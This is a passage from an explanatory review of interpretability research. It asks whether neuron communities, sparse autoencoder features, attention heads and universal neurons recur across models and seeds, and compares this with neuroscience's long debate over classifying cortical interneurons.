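4. Test the communities on new prompts. A community passes if removing it changes the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers changes the prediction little.

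One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". On typical prompts ending in "an", removing the six changes the prediction greatly (a median KL divergence of 4.99). Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and another four that are active on most kinds of text changes it very little (0.053).

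The six neurons can largely replace one another. When the other neurons in their layers are removed, also removing any one of the six makes almost no difference, but removing all six has a large effect. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered, just as ablation alone can hide the role of the name movers.

On 10.3 percent of new prompts, at least one community passes the test, though the test may cover only one layer's contribution to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues also swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and depth the same. In this comparison, the real communities passed on about 10 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones on about 3 percent. This is strong evidence that many communities reflect how neurons work together, not just which layers they are in.

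Shilov and colleagues named the communities in a separate step. They wrote a list of eight classes, divided into 23 finer labels, and had a language model assign one main label to each of 5,281 communities.

| Class | Example of what a community does | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | completes "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | makes "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
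| Formatting | closes a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | favours football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | finishes a split name | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | adds two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | picks a word that can follow "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | has varied or unclear effects | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The groups of neurons and the effects of removing them are discovered, because nobody specified them in advance. Shilov and colleagues imposed the eight classes and the rule that each community gets one main label. For example, they list a community that completes HTML closing tags among those that copy from context, but their instructions to the language model place closing tags under formatting. Those instructions also state how common two of the finer labels should be, based on an earlier review by hand. The percentages therefore aren't independent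 evidence that the model's computations fall into eight types, and Shilov and colleagues present the classes only as an illustration.

The boundaries of the communities also depend partly on the settings researchers choose. Communities from the best single setting of the Leiden algorithm explain 5.7 percent of prompts, and combining all six settings raises this to 10.3 percent because each produces different communities. At each setting, a neuron can belong to only one community, even if it takes part in several computations. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this may separate neurons that work together.

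### How one feature becomes several

Sparse autoencoders drop the requirement that a unit match any part of the architecture. If f lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector x as x̂ = W f + b, where each column of W is one feature's direction. In the standard design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once and λ sets its weight. Researchers choose the total number of features before training starts.

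The number of features in a sparse autoencoder affects what they represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. In a larger sparse autoencoder, three features replace it: one for letters in base64, one for digits and one for encoded text. This is called **feature splitting**.

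Splitting features can also combine ideas that were separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only its "blue square" feature. The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine combinations because fewer features are active, although the network is the same in both cases.

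To measure how often this happens, Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder usually improved it, because they added information the smaller one had missed. Features with a close counterpart usually made it worse, because they duplicated information already there. In the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smallest one's 768. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure".

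Larger sets therefore add new information as well as dividing old information more finely. Leask and colleagues also tested whether the finer features were basic units by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so they don't form a complete list of basic units either.

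### The same model with different features

The random seed affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns, even when the number of features stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, from different random starting points. They matched the features of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the runs shared 42 percent of their features. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, they shared 30 percent.

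Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these features had clear descriptions that correctly predicted when they would be active, so a good description is not evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if one appears in at most 5 percent. The type of sparse autoencoder made a large difference:

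| Type | How it limits active features | Stable | Unstable | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | penalises their total strength | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | learns a cutoff for each feature | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | keeps the 64 strongest | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

In each row, about 60 features were active at once on average, so their number doesn't explain the difference. The most stable type also reconstructs the activations least accurately, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability. With TopK, 38 percent of features fall in neither the stable nor the unstable group. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8 percent of TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

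The unstable features contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features of each kind and measured how much worse the predictions became. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them because they are active less often. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling or punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or meanings.

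Different runs place their unstable features in much the same region of the space but divide that region differently, so these features are not just noise. Suppose, for example, that one run describes a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Positive combinations of either set can reach every point in the plane, so both runs recover the same plane. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared.

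The best reason to check that a feature is stable before trusting its name comes from a control experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few of the resulting features were stable, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score highly.

### The shape a concept is expected to have

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder can detect only concepts with a certain shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie on a line at −3, 1 and 3. Any such feature active at 1 must also be active at −3 or 3, so none can respond only to the middle concept. TopK features separate concepts by angle, which doesn't help here because 1 and 3 lie in the same direction from zero.

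Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points. They scored how well the best features picked out each cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one that it could not. In another test, each cluster varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when it had more active features than the cluster had dimensions. TopK uses the same number of active features for every input, so one setting cannot suit both simple and complex concepts.

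Hindupur and colleagues then designed a type of sparse autoencoder called SpaDE, which activates features according to their distance from learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the separation test. But it relies on concepts being separated by distance, and it sometimes split a single cluster into smaller ones. The researchers don't present it as the best type for every purpose, and they doubt that one exists.

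All these designs also represent a concept with separate directions, which fits poorly if the concept varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges years, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces. The sparse autoencoders covered each curve or surface with many overlapping features. Among the features for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit. A feature for one decade may be useful, but it marks off part of a continuous range.

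Clustering the features to recover the whole curve would again give a result that depends on how similarity is measured. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Comparing the features' directions failed to separate the three concepts, because features that cover different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. Measures based on which features are active together worked much better.

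### Useful without being unique

Most of these researchers still recommend sparse autoencoders for some purposes. Paulo and Belrose describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. This fits Dupré's pluralism and still allows some features to be better than others. Gerasimov and colleagues, for instance, collected the most stable features from many runs and used them to build a new sparse autoencoder that reconstructed the activations almost as well as the originals.

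A feature can also affect a model's behaviour without being the only possible unit. If strengthening a feature makes a model refuse harmful requests, an engineer can use it even if another run would have found a different feature with the same effect. Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods can work, but their caution about ablation applies here too: success on the tested prompts doesn't show that the feature will work against new attacks. They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Two explanations of a feature may likewise fit every experiment so far but predict different results for the next one.

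The choice of unit can matter in practice. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's internal state along the curve for days of the week, from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They argue that strengthening one feature is often less reliable because it can push the state off the curve, into a region the model does not normally use.

Uniqueness and completeness matter most for claims about what a model lacks. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. A single sparse autoencoder can't support that conclusion, because a feature missing from one run may appear in the next.

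## Do the same types return when a model is trained again?

Induction heads and previous-token heads reliably reappear when researchers retrain a model from a new random seed, but usually in different positions in the network. Many middle-layer heads have no close match in the new run, and only a small share of individual neurons reappear.

A group of heads found in one model may exist only because of the random seed used in training, as many sparse autoencoder features do. If the group appears in models trained from many seeds, something common to all the runs must be producing it. On Boyd's view, such a shared cause is a large part of what makes a type real. But recurrence isn't evidence of gaps between types, because a continuum can recur just as reliably. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it exists in another seed.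 Some researchers do check. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their two-layer model from four seeds for the susceptibility map.

### Finding the same head in another model

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary and does not carry over between models, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, does not change what the model does. Layers have a fixed order, however, so a head's depth could carry over.

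In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a head's position in one model did not predict its score in another. They computed the score from each head's attention, and it tends to be low at certain heads when a model is making something up. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each head in one can be paired with the head at the same layer and number in the other. For one made-up token, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.04 across all 1,024 pairs. Head 13 of layer 30 scored close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report the same mismatch for other made-up tokens. If whole layers had scored alike in the two models, there would have been some correlation, so a head's layer alone does not seem to have predicted its score well either.

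The information in the attention patterns did carry over to other models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a monitor that does not use head numbers, and it detected made-up answers and jailbreaks in models not used in its training. It did better than a method that first matched the heads and then applied an ordinary classifier.

Weights are also hard to compare between runs, because each run can use its own directions in the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, so their weights look different even when their activations match after alignment. Attention patterns can be compared directly as long as the models split text into the same tokens, because the attention weight from the ninth token to the fourth is then the same measurement in every run.

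### Attention patterns in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used attention patterns to match heads between seeds. They trained 24 small architectures 50 times each, varying the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the presence of MLPs and the training algorithm. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each of two algorithms, which makes 26 architectures in all. For each architecture, they took one run as a reference and scored its heads as follows:

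1. Record the attention patterns of the reference run and another run on 100 prompts.
2. For each pair of heads in the same layer, treat the two patterns as long lists of weights, calculate their cosine similarity, and average it over the prompts.
3. Keep only the score of the best match for each reference head.
4. Repeat this for every other run and average the best scores.

If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, its stability is 0.75.

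In the model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. The other 8- and 12-layer models were also least stable near the middle, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, so depth is a better guide to matches between seeds than it was between Llama and Mistral.

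The high scores in early layers are weaker evidence for types than they seem. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the same layer resemble one another in early and late layers but are more distinctive in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer are alike, any of them will match well. Several heads can also share one best match, so a layer with eight previous-token heads could match a layer with only one. Even untrained models might score close to 1.0, since heads with random weights usually spread their attention almost evenly.

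Stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall is probably arithmetic. Take one head that attends only to the current token and another that attends evenly to every token it can read. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n),

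which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two very different heads can therefore look fairly similar on a short prompt.

In Bali and colleagues' experiments, training with AdamW instead of Adam also made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, while perplexity hardly changed. The two algorithms differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay may lead different runs towards the same solution, but smaller weights can also make attention more even, which would raise the similarity between almost any two patterns. A comparison with deliberately mismatched heads would help separate these explanations.

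Unstable heads also contribute to the model's performance. In deeper layers, removing a less stable head tended to increase perplexity more than removing a more stable one, although the correlations were small and uneven.

### The same job in different heads

A type can return even when its individual heads have no close match. Suppose that in one run a single head both finds repeated words and joins the pieces of long words, while in another run two heads do these jobs separately. The combined head would match neither of the specialised ones well. But Bali and colleagues' test is too lenient in one respect. It leaves out the OV circuit, so a name mover in one run could match a negative name mover in another.

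Even the number of heads behind a behaviour can change from run to run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten runs of Pythia-160m, all 91 to 99 percent accurate on the task that Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest sufficient set the search found had five. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and 23.6 percent in another. For induction, the search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads.

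In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a type that returns in new positions. They trained a 12-layer model on English three times. The runs began with identical random weights in every layer but differed in their tokenizers, token embeddings and order of training texts. They then repeated the experiment with layers already trained on something else. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3 on repeated random tokens.

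| Starting layers | Positions with an induction head in any run | Positions shared by all three runs | Average overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Trained on sequences of brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Trained on parts of speech | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Trained on English | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |

The overlap is the number of positions that two runs share, divided by the number that either run uses. When runs started from random layers, no two put an induction head in the same position, even though the random weights were the same. But models that already had induction heads kept them through further training, even with a new vocabulary. Small accidents early in training therefore seem to affect where the heads form, but not whether they form.

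The timing of previous-token heads varies less between training runs than their position does. Trott trained followed nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia and recorded the score of the strongest previous-token head at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, strong heads emerged at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

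Heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word may behave similarly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for these heads in nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that the layers containing them vary between seeds.

### Universal neurons

Neurons offer a stricter test than heads, because a model has far more of them and each produces only one number. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran models from five seeds on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron's activity with that of every neuron in the other four. With so many candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. They therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and calculated

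excess = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture).

A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron **universal** if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no cutoff is principled. By this rule, 1.2 percent of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small.

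Most of these neurons had clear descriptions, and Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one word or piece of a word | first two layers |
| Alphabet | one letter, and words that begin with it | not reported separately |
| Previous-token | the preceding token, such as one with a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
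| Position | how far into the text the token is | layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals or verb forms | no particular layers |
| Semantic | a topic, such as medicine or Japan | not reported |

Gurnee and colleagues identified the universal neurons from data but defined the families themselves. They inspected many neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests for the properties they had noticed.

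They also classified neurons by their outputs, and the same types returned even though few individual neurons did. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of words became common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same sequence.

Another group of neurons, which increase or decrease a head's attention to the first token, helps to explain sink heads. In GPT-2 medium, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter when it reads the first token than when it reads an average token, so moving attention to the first token almost switches the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one such neuron's influence on a head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

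Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later measured how the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small changes during training:

| Minimum excess | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. But the share depends far more on the cutoff than on the amount of training, which suggests that universality is a matter of degree. The study reused five published GPT-2 small models that Gurnee and colleagues had examined, so it is not an independent replication.

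Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. This is surprising because the others make up about 94 percent of the total, and the experiment is worth repeating in other models. The first layer accounted for a disproportionate part of the damage, so the result may reflect the role of a few early neurons more than that of universal neurons in general.

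### Induction heads under compressed attention

Changing the architecture may affect where a type forms. In ordinary attention, each head computes its keys (which other positions match against) and values (which they copy) directly from the residual stream. To save memory, multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses in some of its large models, first compresses the vector at each position into a shorter one. All the heads in the layer then compute their keys and values mainly from this shared vector.

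In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) scored the 192 heads of a 24-layer model in which the heads in each layer share a compressed vector. The five they classed as induction heads were all in layer 12. The four induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' English model, which uses ordinary attention, were each in a different layer. S and colleagues suggest that sharing a compressed vector makes it efficient to have the induction heads in one layer.

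They caution that they studied one model from one seed, with no matching ordinary-attention model for comparison. The five heads' induction scores, from 0.19 to 0.25, were also below Fittschen and colleagues' cutoff of 0.3, although the scores are not directly comparable because S and colleagues used children's stories instead of repeated random tokens. The result justifies training more such models, but it does not yet show that compression moves induction heads.

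### A shared solution or a test that any network passes?

Induction heads may return because continuing repeated text helps every language model predict the next token. But a type would also seem to return if its test gave a positive result in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper collects similar cases in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

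Sparse autoencoders are one such case, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed using a GPT-2 with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for Pythia models, whose features got similar description scores whether the weights were trained or randomised. Finding many well-described features in ten different models would therefore not show that the models had learned the same thing.

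An untrained network with the same architecture is a simple control for this. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses one to test a method for finding features in individual dimensions of a model. Of 175 possible features, the method found none in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between token embeddings, which persist even when the weights are random.

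The induction test passes this control easily. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, heads that attended evenly would score about 0.008, and an untrained model scored about 0.006. Trott's earliest checkpoints provide the same control for previous-token heads, since the scores stayed low for some time after training began.

The untrained control can't show that a type solves a particular task, because training on any data might produce it. Showing that requires a model trained on data the type would not help predict. Fittschen and colleagues came close by training a model on sequences of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually close but brackets of different types may cross. That model formed no induction heads, whereas models trained on English or on its parts of speech did. The bracket language has only 128 symbols, so they recur constantly. Repetition alone is evidently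 not enough to produce induction heads. Presumably, what followed a symbol last time must also help predict what follows it now.

Fittschen and colleagues also tested what the heads contribute. They copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from the English model into a model with random weights. After training on 30 million words, the new model had 79 percent of the advantage that copying every layer would have given it. Copying six random heads from the same layers instead gave only 37 percent, so depth cannot explain the difference. A circuit they built by hand, without copying trained weights, gave the full advantage. This advantage shrank with longer training, as models that started from random weights formed their own induction heads. Few other named types have such strong evidence of being a shared solution.

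Researchers can test whether a head is labeled correctly by changing the input. They can replace the second half of a repeated sequence with new random tokens and measure attention to the same positions as before. The score should fall to about chance if the head matches tokens, but will stay the same if the head always attends a fixed distance back. The novelty profile that appeared in all 17 language models needs similar controls, because nearly half of their heads fit it. If the profile also appeared in untrained models, or remained after researchers shuffled the symbols, its recurrence would be weak evidence of what the models had learned.

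## How have neuroscientists argued over the naming of cell types?

Neuroscientists have sorted brain cells into types for more than a century and still have not agreed on a list. They first named cells by their appearance under a microscope, then tried to agree on common terms, and now mostly cluster cells by the genes they use. Much of the dispute concerns the inhibitory interneurons of the cerebral cortex, which release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less likely to fire. They make up about 10 to 30 percent of the cortex's neurons, and their axons (output fibres) usually stay inside it. Most of the rest are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact.

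### Cells named by eye

In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi's staining method made a neuron's branches visible as well as its body. Golgi thought that neurons with long axons controlled movement and those with short axons handled sensation. Santiago Ramón y Cajal rejected this idea and renamed the two groups by axon length, with no claim about function, as DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues (2013) recount in *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons*.

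Later names also described what people saw. The axon of a **chandelier cell** ends in short vertical rows of contacts that look like candlesticks and sit where a pyramidal cell's axon begins. The axon of a **Martinotti cell** extends upwards, branching near the cell body and again higher up. A **basket cell** has curved end branches, many of which contact the bodies of other neurons.

Some names came to mean different things in different laboratories. Some researchers used "double bouquet cell" for a neuron with two tufts of dendrites (input branches), while others used it for a neuron whose axon hangs down in a tight bundle like a horse's tail. A cell can have either feature without the other. DeFelipe and colleagues suggest calling the second kind "horse-tail cells".

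### Agreeing on terms at Petilla

In 2005 a group of researchers met in Petilla, Cajal's hometown in Spain, to standardise the words for describing interneurons. They covered three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What researchers record | Example groups | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | where the branches go and what they contact | chandelier, basket, Martinotti | often requires identifying the contacted cell too |
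| Electrical behaviour | how the cell fires when given a current | fast-spiking, adapting, irregular | depends heavily on the experimental conditions |
| Gene expression | which marker molecules the cell makes | parvalbumin, somatostatin, VIP | the function of most markers is unknown |

The three kinds of evidence produce groups that overlap but don't match exactly. For example, chandelier cells and many basket cells differ in shape but make the same protein, parvalbumin, so sorting by that marker puts them together. *Many specialists for suppressing cortical excitation*, a 2008 review article, concludes that no single kind of feature is enough to define the classes.

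The Petilla terms gave researchers a shared vocabulary but no shared classification, so two people could describe a cell in the same words and still give it different names. Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues (2020), in *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, attribute this partly to the small samples of the time, of dozens to hundreds of neurons. Researchers also disagreed about which kind of evidence should come first. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*, a 2024 review, says the effort "failed to live up to expectations".

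### Forty-two experts and 320 cells

DeFelipe and colleagues then tested whether experts could at least apply the common names consistently. They borrowed the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's 1874 distinction between a gardener, who groups plants by their use, and a botanist, who groups them to organise knowledge and guide further research. They tried a gardener's classification because too little was known about how interneurons develop and evolve for a botanist's.

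Forty-two experts classified the same 320 interneurons, which came from mice, rats, rabbits, cats, monkeys and humans. They worked from drawings on a website and could rotate 241 of the cells in three dimensions. For each cell, they answered questions about the axon's layout, judged whether enough of the axon was visible, and chose one of nine type names or "other".

On average, two experts agreed on the type less than half the time. They agreed more than 70 percent of the time on each of the other questions, but raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. DeFelipe and colleagues therefore also used Fleiss' pi, which corrects for chance:

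pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two experts each called 10 percent of drawings incomplete at random, they would still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. An observed agreement of 85 percent would then give a pi of only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. In the experiment, the question about completeness similarly had the highest raw agreement but the lowest pi, because the experts considered over 90 percent of the drawings complete enough.

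For the type names, the corrected agreement varied widely:

| Agreement | Names |
|---|---|
| Highest | chandelier |
| High or medium | Martinotti, horse-tail, neurogliaform (a small, dense axon around the cell body) |
| Low | large basket, common basket, arcade, Cajal–Retzius, "common type" (no striking shape) |

For two of the cells, 41 of the 42 experts chose "Martinotti". Another cell got 15 votes for large basket, 12 for common basket, 12 for common type and 2 for arcade. Agreement rose when DeFelipe and colleagues merged the two basket types with the common type, and fell when they merged Martinotti or chandelier cells with any other type.

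Some experts seem to have disagreed about what a name meant, not just about which cells fitted it. DeFelipe and colleagues built a statistical model of each expert's answers. When one expert called a cell a common basket cell, there was a 75 percent chance that they would also describe its axon as staying within 300 micrometres of the cell body horizontally. For another expert, the chance was 27 percent. The two experts had similar ideas of a Martinotti cell, and both almost always described its axon as extending into other layers.

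Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues (2019) later published the full data in *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists*, including answers from six more people who had not finished. Participants typed 251 different names of their own under "other", and one assigned 38 cells to a type without naming it. The website also showed ten cells upside down, which matters for types defined by an axon that rises or descends. But everyone saw the same upside-down images, so this probably explains little of the disagreement.

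Experts sometimes disagreed with their own earlier labels too. DeFelipe and colleagues report that authors often named a cell differently than they had in their own earlier publication. Mihaljević and colleagues compared 104 labels from four experts with those experts' earlier labels for the same cells, and found that about 86 percent matched. But they used only four broad types, counting large basket, common basket and arcade cells all as basket cells. Experts may well be consistent about broad names but not finer ones.

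DeFelipe and colleagues conclude that the gardener's approach is untenable for now. That is fair for the finer names, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the cells themselves. The website showed each cell's shape and species and, where known, its brain area and layer, but not the electrical or molecular measurements that experts would often have had in their own laboratories. Experts might also disagree about basket cells because the cells vary continuously or several real types look alike. Existing schemes already divided these cells differently. *Towards a supervised classification of neocortical interneuron morphologies* (2018) mentions one with large, nest and small basket cells and another with only large and common ones.

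### From a piece of brain to a tree of types

Single-cell RNA sequencing offered a way to classify cells without asking experts to look at them. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes are active. Older methods measured the average for a whole piece of tissue. In *The Human Cell Atlas*, Regev, Teichmann and colleagues (2017) compare this to trying to understand New York or Mumbai from the average properties of its inhabitants. The newer method measures each cell separately:

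1. Break up fresh tissue into single cells, or extract the nuclei from frozen tissue.
2. Isolate the cells. Early researchers picked them out by hand, while newer devices enclose each one in a droplet and process tens of thousands at a time.
3. Count the RNA from each gene, which turns every cell into a list of thousands of numbers.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to group cells with similar lists.
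5. Join the most similar clusters, then the most similar groups of clusters, until everything forms one tree.
6. Compare the clusters with older types and name them after those types or after genes that distinguish them.

In the cortex, the first branches of the tree separate neurons from other cells, and excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones. The next splits among inhibitory neurons follow the parts of the embryo where the cells were born. The tree itself is weak evidence, because an algorithm of this kind would produce one from any data. The match with embryonic origin is much better evidence, because separate research on development established where the cells were born.

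The number of types has grown quickly. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has contributed to a series of mouse atlases:

| Year | Part of the mouse brain | Cells | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | one visual area | about 1,700 | 49 |
| 2018 | one visual and one motor area | about 24,000 | 133 |
| 2023 | whole brain | about 4 million | 5,322 |

Adding regions explains part of this growth. Most excitatory types in the 2018 atlas occurred in only one of its two areas, so the second area added many new ones. But most inhibitory types occurred in both areas, and their number still rose from 23 to 61. Most of that increase must come from larger samples of cells and changes in method. A larger sample can reveal rare types, but it also lets an algorithm divide a gradual change into smaller steps.

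The count also depends on which level of the hierarchy researchers use. The 5,322 types of 2023 are the atlas's finest clusters, which it groups into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. Stricter criteria also reduce the count. The 2024 review reports 28 types of inhibitory neuron in the mouse's main visual area when shape, electrical behaviour and gene expression must all be consistent. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, also from 2024, describes the classification as still debated and uses four main subclasses based on marker molecules.

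A cluster may also reflect a temporary condition of the cells in it. Regev and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have no rigorous definition of a cell type or a cell state. "Type" usually implies something lasting, while a state may last only as long as a shortage of nutrients. Both affect which genes a cell uses, so a single measurement may not distinguish them.

### A shared tree with uncertain boundaries

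Yuste and colleagues, a group of more than 70 researchers, propose that the field adopt one taxonomy based on gene expression. They estimate that each region of the cortex has about 100 cell types. Their main argument is that no other method can measure so many cells in such detail. They add that genes underlie a cell's shape and function, that related genes allow comparisons between species, and that marker genes let researchers label or control the cells of one type.

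Yuste and colleagues propose a hierarchical taxonomy, which would partly settle the old dispute between "lumpers", who prefer few broad types, and "splitters", who prefer many narrow ones, because both could use the same tree at different levels. The taxonomy would also be probabilistic, so a new cell might have a 70 percent chance of belonging to one type and a 30 percent chance of belonging to another. Yuste and colleagues expect some boundaries between types to be sharp and others soft, and they concede that a simple tree may not fit all the relationships between cells.

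Basing the classification on gene expression is more contentious, because neuroscientists have traditionally cared most about a neuron's shape, firing and connections. Yuste and colleagues report that gene expression agrees well with these properties for the major groups, but say this is largely untested for the finest ones. In the mouse visual cortex, for example, excitatory neurons on different major branches of the tree send their axons to different places, while the destinations of the finer types overlap. Yuste and colleagues suggest that these connections may form early in life and leave little trace in the genes that adult cells use.

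Yuste and colleagues argue that mismatches between gene-expression clusters and other measurements do not undermine a taxonomy based mainly on gene expression. That is reasonable if the taxonomy is mainly a filing system to which people can attach other facts. It is less convincing if the finest clusters are supposed to be real types, because disagreement with independent measurements is then one of the few kinds of evidence that could count against them. Yuste and colleagues themselves call for checks against other kinds of data.

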